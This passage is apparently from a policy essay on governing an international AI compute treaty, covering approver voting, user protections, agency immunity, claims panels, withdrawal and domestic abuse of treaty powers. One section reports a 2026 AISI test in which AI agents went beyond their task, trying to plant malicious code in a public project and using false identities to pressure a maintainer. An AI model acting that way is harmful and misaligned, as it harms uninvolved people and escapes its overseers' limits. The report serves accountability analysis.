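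The effect is reversed when some approvers want to relax a rule. If the chips leave the factory with a cap of 10²³, the most cautious approver can keep it there. Unanimity therefore favours the first ruleset, so states should expect their hardest negotiations before the first chip is made. If the rules have expiry dates, however, a refusal to agree might lead to a lockdown instead of leaving the old rules in place, which would give the strongest position to the approver that minds a lockdown least.

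Voting by *k* of *n* also reduces the risk from lost keys, each of which has the same effect as a permanent refusal. Under unanimity, one lost key would prevent the approvers from ever changing the ruleset, unless the designers had provided a way to replace the key. With a threshold of seven out of ten, the approvers could still change the ruleset if three single-vote approvers lost their keys.

A more serious problem is that an update can change the procedure for approving later updates, including the list of those who may sign. Petrie and Aarne describe this flexibility as useful, and states would need it to admit new members. But under a seven-of-ten rule, seven approvers could sign an update that removes the other three, and four of the seven might later have enough votes to remove the rest. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that different kinds of update could need different numbers of signatures.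 The treaty should require unanimity for any change to the list of approvers or the threshold, and let a smaller number of approvers adjust a training cap within a fixed range. Devices would have to enforce this distinction themselves, or seven approvers could pass off a change of membership as a routine update.

Smaller states have little to gain from either system unless the major powers need their cooperation. Aarne and Petrie propose giving them a joint signature as a bloc, which would at least prevent the United States and China from changing the rules without them. The bloc would need its own voting rule, and a major power could try to win over enough of its members to control the signature. But a state that expects to usually be in the majority might prefer *k* of *n*, because that rule would help the others restrain any single power that became too strong.

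### Rights that no update could remove

All of these voting rules protect approvers from one another, but they do much less to protect a university or a small company, which has no key and could be harmed by a rule that every approver supports. Aarne and Petrie describe several protections for users, but each one either reduces safety or is difficult to build.

A baseline ruleset is a simple, permanent set of rules that a device falls back on when its current ruleset or licence expires. It would always permit small computations, so no authority could completely stop people from using their chips. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. It would also weaken blackmail, because refusing to sign a new ruleset or licence would restrict large projects but not ordinary users. States might then be more willing to accept being outvoted, since they could reject a new ruleset and still run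 small systems.

The baseline is hard to build because nobody can reliably correct it later. If the approvers could force changes to it, they could also remove the rights it protects, so faults can be repaired only if owners agree. The device also has to confirm that it belongs to a small cluster whose outside connections are too slow for it to contribute to a larger one.

It is also unclear how much computing the baseline should allow. Petrie and Aarne warn that a generous baseline would leave little for the treaty to govern, while a very low one would hardly differ from having none. The right level may also change over time. Suppose the baseline permits any cluster of 16 H100 chips, and the computing needed for a given capability continues to fall by a factor of three each year. After five years, those 16 chips could do work that would have needed about 3,900 at the start.

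Approvers could also permanently approve particular workloads. They might sign a specific medical model with specific safeguards, or a widely used weather simulation, and every device would then run it whatever happened to the ruleset. If they did this for most popular models, many data centres could serve customers without a licence, and only developers would need one. No foreign official could then stop a hospital's diagnostic system by withholding a signature.

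Permanent permission is risky because people often discover what a model can do only after its release. If somebody finds three years later that the medical model can help design a pathogen, the approvers can't withdraw their permission. The treaty would also have to settle who may grant permanent permission. If a single state could, it might permanently exempt its own most dangerous systems from the international rules. Requiring unanimous approval would prevent that, and a long period of testing beforehand would reduce the risk of discovering a dangerous ability too late. Still, the approvers should probably limit permanent permission to models whose abilities fall well short of anything the treaty is meant to prevent.

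Rules that limit future rules would protect users more broadly, by preventing whole categories of abuse in advance. They are also the part of Dalrymple's aim that has proved hardest to specify. A principle such as "no future rule may disadvantage a particular state" is easy to put in a treaty, but an engineer would have to turn it into a test that a device could apply to any update. Almost every technical limit affects some states more than others, so a test strict enough to catch subtle discrimination might also reject a reasonable cap on training.

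One rule of this type, a ratchet, is much easier to specify. It lets the chips' rules become looser but never stricter. It might not even need special programming, because owners who aren't forced to update will install only the versions that allow them to do more. Owners who bought chips under a ratchet would never have to worry about a later version adding a reporting duty or an off-switch.

But under a ratchet, states could not tighten a cap after discovering a new danger, or make owners install a repair for a faulty ruleset. The first ruleset would therefore have to be extremely strict, banning all large computations except those the approvers had found to be safe. Later rulesets would add exceptions. Aarne and Petrie think states might accept such a strict start after a major incident that convinced them of the danger but left its extent unclear. If approvers had to agree unanimously,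 the most cautious one would control how fast the rules loosened. Better algorithms could make even the initial cap too loose.

Until engineers can build such protections, users would have to rely mostly on law. Aarne and Petrie recommend that states commit, perhaps in their constitutions, to using enforcement devices only against genuine threats to international security. They also say that states should put them only on specialised AI chips and never on personal devices. Such commitments are useful, but an approver that broke them would still have a working key.

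### When one party is no longer bound

An enforced ruleset is meant to reassure states that no member can suddenly abandon the agreement. A country could still leave gradually by making chips without the devices, but other members would have time to notice and respond. This reassurance depends on the devices working equally well everywhere.

Aarne and Petrie worry most about a one-sided failure, in which one state's chips stop enforcing the rules while everyone else's still do. If that state is an approver, it can refuse to sign an update that would repair the fault, or one that would free the other states' chips to catch up. Its veto, meant to protect it from abuse, would help it hold its rivals to rules it no longer obeys. If the arrangement has no extensions, the state could also shut down its rivals' chips by letting the current ruleset expire. Aarne and Petrie think the mere possibility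 of such a failure might make an enforced ruleset unacceptable to some major states.

A verification-only agreement would limit this advantage. Its devices don't prevent anyone from breaking the rules, so cheating is easier to start. But a state that detects cheating can respond the same day, because its own chips don't restrict it. The cheater gains only the time before it is caught, whereas under an enforced ruleset it also gains the time its rivals need to remove the restrictions from their own chips. Aarne and Petrie conclude from this, with some support from a simple model of two rival states, that verification-only agreements would probably be more stable. They assume that such an agreement would adequately address the dangers of AI as long as the verification worked.

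Aarne and Petrie's argument is persuasive for slow races but weaker for fast ones. When a verification-only agreement fails, both sides own many unrestricted chips and can immediately do what they had forbidden. An enforced ruleset would be safer if a few hours of rule-breaking could cause a catastrophe or give one side a decisive lead, but Aarne and Petrie did not find this particularly plausible in April 2025. At the speed assumed earlier, a data centre with 50,000 H100 chips would reach the training cap set by both treaty drafts in about 11 hours. A model at that cap would probably not be decisive by itself, but better algorithms could shorten the time needed for a catastrophe or a decisive lead.

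States might therefore combine the two approaches. Aarne and Petrie suggest using the chips to block the most dangerous kinds of training, and relying on verified test results for other powerful models. The chips would then enforce fewer rules, so approvers would have fewer changes to argue about and fewer chances to insert a rule that favours themselves.

The voting rule also affects how much harm a one-sided failure can do. Under unanimity, the state whose chips no longer obey the rules can block a repair alone. Under the seven-of-ten rule, blocking takes four votes, so that state would have to hold four itself or find allies willing to stay bound while it was free. The treaty could go further and let the other approvers release their own chips without the suspected state's signature. This release would turn an enforced ruleset into something close to a verification-only agreement when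 it failed. A group of states tired of the rules could then invent an accusation to escape them, so the release should also require a finding by inspectors whom neither the accusers nor the accused had chosen.

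## Complaints, compensation and withdrawal

Some abuses will get past the inspection rules, the monitors and the approvers. An inspector might visit the 50,000-chip data centre, memorise a training method that cost the company $200 million to develop, and sell it to a rival. A year later, the rival might release a model that works suspiciously like the company's own. The company could try to sue, complain to whatever review body the treaty provides, or ask its government to take up the case. If all of that failed, the government could leave the treaty.

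### Why a lawsuit would probably fail

A national court would probably dismiss a claim against the agency without looking at the evidence, because states usually give the international organisations they create immunity from lawsuits. The UN's immunity, under a 1946 convention, covers every form of legal process unless the UN expressly waives it. Immunity protects an agency from members that might use their own courts to control it. Without it, a Chinese judge could order inspectors to hand over their notes on American laboratories, or an American judge could forbid inspectors to enter those laboratories.

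The inspector would usually have immunity too, at least for official acts. The director-general could waive it, but few inspectors could pay $200 million.

Courts have narrowed this immunity only slightly. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court ruled that some organisations have no more immunity in American courts than foreign governments, which can be sued over their commercial activities. The claimants were Indian farmers and fishermen who said a power plant financed by the corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm, had damaged their land and water. They lost because lower courts found that their claim was not based on commercial activity in the United States. Inspecting a data centre is hardly a commercial activity, so the ruling would do little to help an AI company. The European Court of Human Rights considers whether claimants have another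 way to get a hearing, but in 2013 it upheld the UN's immunity against relatives of people killed at Srebrenica, even though they had no other way to get one.

### Responsibility without a remedy

Immunity stops a court from hearing the case, but it doesn't make the conduct lawful. Under the 2011 Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations, drafted by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, an organisation is responsible for conduct that counts as its own and breaches one of its international obligations. An official's conduct counts as the organisation's if he acts in his official capacity and within the organisation's functions, even if he disobeys instructions. The agency therefore couldn't escape responsibility merely by showing that it had told inspectors to keep secrets. It would owe full reparation, which can mean restoring what the victim lost,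 paying compensation, or acknowledging the breach or apologising.

The Articles are not a treaty, and no court can enforce them. They set out what an organisation owes to states and other organisations, but leave open what a company or a person may claim. They also cover only wrongful acts, and an AI treaty would permit many acts that cause harm. Under the ISIA draft on the If Anyone Builds It website, the agency may release detailed information about a model it has tested, even to the public, if the director-general thinks this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. A company that lost its secrets this way could not point to any breach, and neither could an owner that had to switch off its chips because the agency had no adequate way to check them. The treaty would have to promise compensation for lawful harm as well, as many governments do when they take private land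 for a road.

The cholera epidemic in Haiti shows that people harmed by an international organization may have no way to obtain compensation. In October 2010 sewage from a UN peacekeeping camp contaminated a river, and cholera, which Haiti had not recorded for at least a century, spread through the country. About 10,000 people died and some 800,000 fell ill. The 1946 convention requires the UN to provide some way of settling private claims against it, and its agreement with Haiti called for a claims commission, but nobody ever set one up. Lawyers for 5,000 victims filed claims with the UN in 2011. The UN replied in 2013 that it could not receive them because they would involve a review of political and policy matters.

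The victims then sued in New York, arguing that the UN could not claim immunity under the convention while ignoring its duty under the same convention to offer another remedy. In August 2016 a federal appeals court held that the immunity did not depend on the duty. That December Ban Ki-moon, the secretary-general, apologised for the UN's response and proposed $400 million of aid, to be funded by voluntary contributions. UN human rights experts reported in 2020 that the organisation had raised only about 5 per cent of this sum, or roughly $25 for each person who had fallen ill.

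The UN had promised in advance to provide a remedy, but left itself to set one up after the harm was done. An AI treaty could avoid this by appointing a claims panel before the first inspection and making the agency's immunity conditional on the panel hearing claims on time. If a claimant had no hearing within, say, six months, the case could go to a national court named in the treaty.

Compensation would also need a source of money. A single claim for $200 million is about twice what the OPCW spends in a year, and members are not normally liable for an organisation's debts. If an inspectorate made 1,000 visits a year and only one in 100 wrongly idled 50,000 chips for three days, the losses would still come to $72 million a year. The treaty would probably need a compensation fund, with a cap on each claim. If the fund came out of general dues, though, a government that had directed an abuse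 would pay only a fraction of the cost, as the United States did after the Bustani judgment. The fund should therefore be able to recover the money from that government. There is some basis for this in the 2011 Articles, under which a member can be held responsible if it evades one of its own obligations by getting the organisation to act in its place.

### Who may complain, and who decides

Several organisations have review bodies that can operate despite the organisation's immunity, because the organisation agreed to them. These bodies differ considerably in who can bring a complaint and how much they can do about it.

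| Review body | Who may complain | Who decides | Does the decision bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank Inspection Panel | Two or more people whom a Bank project has harmed or may harm | The panel investigates if the Bank's board agrees; the board chooses the response | No |
| UN Ombudsperson | A person or company on the sanctions list for Islamic State and Al-Qaida | One independent official makes a recommendation | Usually, if the recommendation is for removal |
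| Staff tribunals | Employees of the organisation | Independent judges | Yes |
| Arbitration under IAEA safeguards agreements | The state or the IAEA | Three arbitrators | Yes, but the most important findings are exempt |

The arbitration clause in the IAEA's 1972 model agreement is the closest in subject to an AI inspectorate. The state and the agency each choose an arbitrator, and those two choose a third. But a state cannot go to arbitration over a finding by the agency's board that the agency is unable to verify that nuclear material has stayed out of weapons. This exemption seems to cover the board's 2025 finding against Iran. No use of the clause is publicly known. A company could not invoke it, and would have to persuade its government that a single leaked secret justified a public dispute with the inspectors.

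The OPCW has a commission for disputes between a member state and the organisation over leaked secrets. A company cannot bring a case to it directly, and the Confidentiality Annex requires only that the commission "consider the case".

Staff tribunals can bind an organisation, but only on behalf of those who work for it. They would help an inspector who lost her job for reporting that a colleague had leaked and sold a company's secrets, but not the company itself.

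Ordinary people can complain to the World Bank Inspection Panel, which the Bank's board created in 1993. They have to show that a project has harmed them or is likely to, and that the Bank failed to follow its own policies. The three panel members can never work for the Bank afterwards, which removes one reason to please it. The panel does not accept complaints from a single individual, so a similar body with the same rule could hear a group of researchers but not one researcher acting alone. The panel cannot award money, and its main power is to publish findings that embarrass the board.

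The UN Ombudsperson's office arose from a dispute more like one an AI researcher might face. In 2001 the UN put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people associated with Al-Qaida, and the European Union froze his assets. He had seen no evidence and had no hearing. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the EU regulation as it applied to him, though the court had no power over the UN list. The following year the Security Council created the Ombudsperson's office so that people on the list could ask an independent official to examine their cases. Kadi came off the UN list in 2012 after using that process, and won a second judgment in Europe in 2013.

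Since 2011, a name that the Ombudsperson recommends removing comes off the sanctions list after 60 days unless the sanctions committee unanimously decides to keep it or a member refers the case to the full Security Council. Because the recommendation takes effect if governments do nothing, the Ombudsperson has considerable power despite having no vote. A petitioner may still never see the secret intelligence against him.

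Kadi had leverage because the UN needed European authorities to freeze his money, and a European court could stop them. National courts could constrain an AI agency in the same way if it relied on national police to close a data centre. But if the agency could stop the chips remotely by refusing to renew a licence, no national official would have to act, and there might be nothing for a national court to annul. A treaty body therefore has a greater need for its own review body when it can enforce its orders more directly.

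Article IX of the ISIA draft, on the If Anyone Builds It site, would allow the agency's research division to monitor the employment and whereabouts of people who used to work on restricted topics, which comes uncomfortably close to keeping a list of them. Under Article VIII, a researcher may ask the same division to clarify or change what counts as restricted, but she has no appeal if it refuses.

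A better review body would combine features of several of these. It could hear complaints from any company or person directly affected, as the Ombudsperson does, and award money, as a staff tribunal does. Its decisions could take effect after 60 days unless two-thirds of all council members voted to overturn them. On a council of only the United States and China, both would have to agree to do so, so neither could protect a favoured inspector alone. The body would need access to the agency's contact and inspection logs, since a victim can seldom prove a leak without them. Filing a complaint should not halt an inspection, because cheats could then use complaints to block inspections. But the body could order inspectors to seal disputed evidence until it ruled.

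### What the treaty drafts provide

Employees of the agency would often be the only people who knew of an abuse. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) already included whistleblower protections, and the ISIA draft devotes a good part of Article X to them. According to the text on If Anyone Builds It, the article protects anyone who in good faith gives the agency or a member state credible information about violations of the treaty or other activities that seriously risk human extinction. Members must prevent all retaliation, from dismissal to violence, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Contracts that forbid such disclosures are void. On paper, this is very strong protection for an engineer who knows about a hidden data centre, although the article promises "incentives" without naming any.

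An inspector who knows that her colleague is selling secrets has a much weaker position. The article covers a broad class of people that includes her, but it may not cover her information. All of its examples, such as concealed chips, prohibited training and false declarations, concern states and developers. She could argue that a leak violates the treaty, because the same article requires inspectors to take "absolute care" of sensitive information. That argument would be harder to make about biased findings, since the articles on the agency and its inspections don't require staff to be impartial.

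Even if the article covers an agency employee who reports the sale of secrets, it requires member states, but not the agency, to prevent retaliation. The agency is her employer and is probably immune from national employment law. She can report to the agency, where her superiors may be involved, or to a member state, which may be the buyer. The article doesn't protect her if she tells anyone else.

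The article does name one treaty violation that the agency's own staff could commit, which is revealing a whistleblower's identity without authority. It refers such cases to the third paragraph of Article XI, but that paragraph deals with states. The council can require more monitoring, take away AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend protective actions, and none of these makes sense against an individual official.

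The rest of Article XI has the same gap. Only a member state can start a dispute, by raising concerns about the "implementation of this treaty", a phrase that is probably broad enough to include misconduct by the agency. But the procedure is written for complaints against another state, which must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, the council decides, and it may ask the Technical Secretariat, which is the agency's own staff, to gather documents and suggest a solution. Staff accused of misconduct could therefore gather the evidence in their own case. The article doesn't provide for an outside investigator or for compensation.

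Article XII allows a state that finds credible evidence of forbidden AI development to sabotage or destroy the equipment as a last resort. The council reviews each action afterwards and can punish a state that acted unnecessarily. The article has no provision for compensating the owner of a data centre that another state destroyed by mistake, and members may not retaliate against "measured" actions.

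Under the coalition draft, the United States and China would presumably both have to consent to any investigation of the common staff or any payment to someone the staff had harmed. If the staff had favoured one government, that government could block the inquiry.

An inspector-general could fill much of this gap. Under the ISIA draft, the conference of all parties could appoint one, since neither the director-general nor the council should choose the person who investigates them. Under the coalition draft, the members without a council seat could make the appointment, which would give them some oversight without a vote on the rules. The whistleblower article would need only a few more words to cover misconduct by staff and to bind the agency itself. The agency could also accept the jurisdiction of the ILO's tribunal from the start, so that an inspector who reported a colleague could bring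 a case there.

### When an overseer's own tests reached outsiders

The victim of an overseer's mistake may have nothing to do with AI development. On 28 July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving its systems. It had been giving a cybersecurity exercise to agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of the exercise with seven models. In ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

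The institute found that the agents' behaviour had caused no real-world harm, though a few actions had limited effects and harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided. The institute's own choices had contributed to the behaviour. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, to see what the models could do at their most capable. Mistakes in the instructions also led agents in some runs to believe that they could not solve the exercise within its limits. AISI acknowledged that it had accepted these risks for earlier models and had not revisited the decision quickly enough. The behaviour began on 25 July. The alert came three days later, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

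AISI and GitHub, the platform the agents had used, removed what the agents had left behind and notified the users whom the agents had contacted. AISI also contacted other affected parties. Its report doesn't mention compensation, and without evidence of loss there may have been little to compensate. But if AISI hadn't told these people who was behind the approaches, they might never have learned. The ISIA draft's articles on inspections and disputes don't require the agency to notify people it has harmed, and a right to complain is much less useful without such a duty.

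The institute soon paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened its control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and revised how it designs them, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It could then resume most testing.

The choice of investigators is less reassuring. Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that the institute had carried out an investigation and published the results, so it had examined itself. On 23 October AISI (2026) followed with a study of why the model had gone beyond its task, and Anthropic also analysed the model, which it had built. Both had the best access to the evidence, but they also had reputations to protect. AISI said that it planned an outside review with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI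 models, but had not yet settled the review's scope. The institute deserves credit for disclosing so much, but a less candid overseer could have withheld much of this information.

Rules for helping victims came last. In October, Narayan announced that the government would develop procedures for handling incidents involving AI agents and supporting the people affected, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*.

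An international agency could easily have the same kind of accident. Article XIII of the ISIA draft allows the agency to require tests of new models, and its officials would run those tests. A software volunteer in Brazil who lost work because of such a test could not start a dispute under Article XI. She could at least try to sue the British government in Britain, whereas the agency would probably be immune. A claims panel should therefore be open to anyone the agency harms, including people the treaty doesn't regulate.

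### When a state would rather defect

If complaints get nowhere, a state can stop cooperating. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of their work on flexHEG devices, offer a simple model of when it would. Two rival states are in an agreement, and each values continued cooperation at 1. One of them can break the agreement in secret and restart the race to develop AI. Let *U* be the value of winning that race, *p* the chance that it ends in a catastrophe for both, and *q* the chance that the first to defect wins if there is no catastrophe. Losing and catastrophe both count as zero. Defecting is then worth *U*(1 − *p*)*q*, and a state stays as long as

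*U*(1 − *p*)*q* < 1.

Aarne and Petrie consider *U* = 1.5 and *p* = 0.1 reasonable. They base *p* partly on a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and assume that an uncontrolled race would be more dangerous than that. With these values, a state stays unless its chance of winning exceeds about 74 per cent.

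Their model has no term for abuse by the people who run the agreement. Adding one is an extension that Aarne and Petrie did not make. Let *a* now be the loss a state expects from such abuse, in the same units. A 20 per cent chance of losing half the value of cooperation, for instance, makes *a* equal to 0.1. Staying is then worth 1 − *a*, and the condition becomes

*U*(1 − *p*)*q* < 1 − *a*.

If *U* is 1.5, *p* is 0.1 and *q* is 0.6, defecting is worth 0.81, so the state tolerates any *a* below 0.19. Other values give very different limits:

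| Value of winning and chance of catastrophe | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.6 | *q* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *U* = 1.5, *p* = 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| *U* = 1.5, *p* = 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| *U* = 2, *p* = 0.1 | 0.10 | Defects even without abuse | Defects even without abuse |

Nobody can measure these inputs, so the exact limits mean little, but part of the pattern probably holds generally. A state that expects to win the race tolerates hardly any abuse, while a weak state has to tolerate a great deal. If *q* is only 0.1, the limit in the first row rises to 0.87. The threat to defect therefore protects the strongest members best, and small states most need a claims panel.

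The theft of a state's secrets can make it tolerate more abuse, despite giving it more reason to be angry, because it then has less to gain by withdrawing. If a captured inspectorate passes a state's best methods to its rival, the state's chance of winning might fall from 0.6 to 0.5, which would raise the abuse it will tolerate from 0.19 to 0.33.

Compensation makes a treaty more stable. In the original example, a state that expected to lose 0.3 through abuse would defect, but it would stay if it trusted a panel to recover half of that, which would reduce its expected loss to 0.15. The state's decision depends on the loss it expects, so a false rumour of bias could lead it to withdraw even though a leak it never discovers would not.

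Fear of catastrophe can also keep states in a treaty. When the chance of catastrophe, *p*, is high enough, no lead in the race is worth the risk. Aarne and Petrie give this threshold as 1/*U*, but their inequality implies 1 − 1/*U*, which is 33 per cent when *U* is 1.5. Abuse raises the threshold to 1 − (1 − *a*)/*U*. If *a* is 0.19 and *U* is still 1.5, states would stay regardless of their prospects only if they put the chance of catastrophe above 46 per cent.

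The model probably makes staying look too attractive, as Aarne and Petrie concede, because it assigns defeat by a rival the same value as extinction, zero. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead, staying in the original example would be worthwhile only with abuse up to 0.08.

### How hard leaving should be

In this model, the defector cheats in secret. A state that withdraws openly gives up surprise, so its chance of winning is lower, and a long notice period lowers it further by giving rivals time to prepare. The notice period is three months in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and New START, 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention, six months in the INF and test-ban treaties, and 12 months in the ISIA draft.

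Article XV in *If Anyone Builds It* lets a state withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. Older arms treaties use much the same words. The state makes this judgement itself, so it could cite a captured inspectorate. Before the 12 months are over, however, it must hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. At $30,000 a chip, the data centre with 50,000 chips would lose $1.5 billion of hardware, and the article provides no compensation. After leaving, the state could still face sabotage or attack if others find credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. The coalition draft also affects states outside it, since according to MIRI, members must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce the ban on them.

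A state with no large clusters has almost no chance of winning an AI race, so its lawful withdrawal under these terms would be little threat to anyone. A state that had lost patience with the agency would do better to cheat, or to expel the inspectors without formally withdrawing. The terms are especially harsh on a state that leaves because the agency abused it, since the same agency would supervise its departure, approve who took custody of its chips, and keep inspecting it for a year.

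North Korea's departure from the NPT shows why the drafters might still want strict withdrawal terms. In March 1993, after the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea accused the agency's officials of partiality and gave the required three months' notice of withdrawal. It suspended the notice one day before the withdrawal took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. It kept its reactor and its plutonium, and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A state that is cheating can make the same complaint of bias as a state that inspectors have wronged, and the notice period did not help distinguish the two.

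Cooperation that anyone can end at once has the opposite weakness. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* explains that AISI gets models before their release under voluntary agreements with developers. In early September 2026 Anthropic did not submit its Mythos 5.1 model. Later that month the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back further models until American officials had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Neither report connected these events with the July tests. By mid-October, after weeks of talks with the US government and the developers, AISI was testing the latest generation again. An overseer in this position has strong reason not to mistreat the companies it tests, but it may also hesitate to offend them.

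A treaty could avoid some of this conflict by separating the limits on AI from the agency that checks them. If an independent panel found serious abuse, the injured state could refuse the agency's inspectors for up to a year and admit substitutes from a list agreed in advance. The state would still be bound by the cap on training, and seals and monitors would stay in place. A state that also refused the substitutes would look much more like it was cheating. A state that wanted to leave the treaty could use the notice period to put its accusations to the panel, and a third country could hold its chips in the meantime.

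## Governments that misuse treaty powers against their own citizens

Withdrawal may protect a state from the treaty's administrators, but it does not protect citizens whose own government misuses the treaty. National police, customs officers and security services would do much of the daily enforcement, and in some countries their existing duties include keeping the government in office.

### From a treaty duty to a police power

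Under the coalition draft, each member must locate its chip clusters, prevent forbidden training runs, stop certain research and track people who could do that research. A government can't do any of this without powers over its citizens. Scher and colleagues list 11 methods for finding chips. Owners would have to report their clusters, and chip sellers would hand over their records. Police might pose as buyers or sellers to catch smugglers. A government could also bundle location tracking with essential security updates, so that owners who wanted protection from hackers would have to reveal where their chips are.

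Searching for chip clusters becomes more intrusive as the treaty covers smaller ones. Scher and colleagues rate satellite pictures as very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 or more Nvidia H100 chips, but don't expect them to help with clusters of 100. Undercover operations help only with clusters of about 100 chips or fewer. A treaty that covered only enormous data centres could therefore be enforced without intruding on most people, but enforcing one that covers small clusters requires informers and undercover police.

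The research rules affect people who own no chips. Article VIII of the coalition draft restricts work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with research on better AI chips and on training outside monitored sites. Where the technical body bans a topic outright, members must not assist the work in any way, including by teaching or publishing. Article IX requires each member to have an agency that stays in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields and punishes violations. Scher and colleagues say the penalties may need to be severe, and suggest in a footnote that states might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

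The number of people an agency would watch depends on what it counts as a neighbouring field. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. An agency that chose the wider definition would watch 14 times as many people. Tens of millions of people have at least some technical knowledge of AI.

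Governments have used international duties against their critics before. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism, which more than 200 countries and territories have promised to apply. In 2020 a Serbian agency used its powers under the resulting laws to demand the bank records of dozens of journalists and civil society groups, although the standards had never required anyone to investigate journalists. The task force began studying such unintended consequences in 2021, and in 2023 it revised its standard on charities to discourage excessive restrictions.

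### How a research ban could silence a critic

Suppose a university researcher finds that the interior ministry's system for recognising faces at demonstrations often misidentifies people. To prove it, she trains a cheap copy of the system and publishes her results and her method, which includes a trick that halves the cost of training.

Article VIII expressly permits research on specific applications, including face recognition. But the ministry argues, perhaps correctly, that the method would also work for general-purpose models. The article restricts methods that would "dramatically reduce" the computing such models need, and it's unclear whether cutting it by half counts. The ministry's own agency makes the first decision. The treaty could keep the case from going further by setting a numerical threshold for the saving and letting the researcher get a binding answer from the technical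 body within, say, ten days.

Next, the agency orders her to take the article down. The draft requires secure arrangements for "reporting and containment of inadvertent discoveries", so a procedure for keeping such work secret would already exist. If the method is dangerous, the agency has good reason to act before a trial, but it doesn't need to suppress her evidence that the police are identifying the wrong people. A judge could limit the order to the method and let her republish the rest of the article immediately. This is probably the most valuable safeguard in the sequence, because it protects her criticism without revealing the method.

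A university may dismiss a researcher accused of banned work without waiting for a court, because hosting or supervising such work is also forbidden. Much of the pressure to dismiss her would disappear if nobody else could be penalized for working with her until a court had ruled. If the agency prosecutes her, it should have to prove that she knew the work was restricted, and only the technical evidence should be secret at trial.

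A researcher who accuses her own government of misusing the treaty might hope to tell foreign officials what has happened. Under the coalition draft, American and Chinese officials may interview researchers, and the researcher's home state may oversee the interview "to ensure no misconduct". This protects her from foreign bullying, but it could put an official of the government she is accusing in the room. Article IX of the ISIA draft, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the agency's own staff conduct the interviews and doesn't mention an observer from the home state. A better rule would let her bring a lawyer of her choice and exclude both governments' officials from part of the conversation.

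In 1979, the United States government went to court to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The writer, Howard Morland, opposed the secrecy surrounding nuclear weapons and had drawn on unclassified sources. The judge blocked publication, partly because wrongly allowing the article might contribute to nuclear annihilation, while wrongly blocking it would only restrict the press. Six months later a newspaper published similar information, and the government dropped the case. As Scher and colleagues note, the Supreme Court therefore never decided whether the underlying law violated the constitution. A government could make the judge's argument about almost any paper on superintelligence, and a judge without technical advice would find it hard to answer.

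### The fear of lasting tyranny

Some opponents of global controls fear a tyranny that nobody can escape or overthrow. The economist Bryan Caplan made this argument in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes. In a passage he quoted on Econlib (2008), he estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. He found it particularly frightening that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the justification for world government.

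Caplan had explained his reasoning in a post on Econlib (2005). He argued that a totalitarian regime lasts only if it finds successors who still believe in it. As long as free countries exist, the regime must either expose those successors to outside influences, which weakens their belief, or fall dangerously behind its rivals. A world government would have no rivals to fall behind, so it could avoid that exposure.

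An AI treaty is far less than a world government, since its members would keep their own laws and armies. But it would slightly relieve the pressure Caplan described, because a dictatorship inside the treaty would have less reason to fear falling behind in AI. Caplan also thought the great technological danger was anything that helps such a regime solve its succession problem. Superintelligence might do that better than any earlier invention, for instance by administering a country for whoever already rules it. His argument therefore counts both for and against a treaty, which might reduce the technological danger but increase the political one.

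It also matters whether the fear of doomsday is exaggerated. Caplan wrote in 2008 that only nuclear war, of all the catastrophes in the book, gave him pause. He set aside the others, including AI. Scher and colleagues ask governments to act even if the chance of extinction is only 10 per cent. Someone who accepts that figure can share Caplan's dislike of world government and still want a treaty.

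The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people harmed by a world government couldn't "vote with their feet" by moving elsewhere. The researcher in the example could escape the interior ministry by emigrating, but a treaty with nearly universal membership would forbid her research almost anywhere she went.

Even people who fear global tyranny don't consider it likely. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, puts its probability over the next century or two at far below 50 per cent even if a world government existed, but argues that the outcome is terrible enough to deserve attention anyway. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* points out that such a regime would first have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change.

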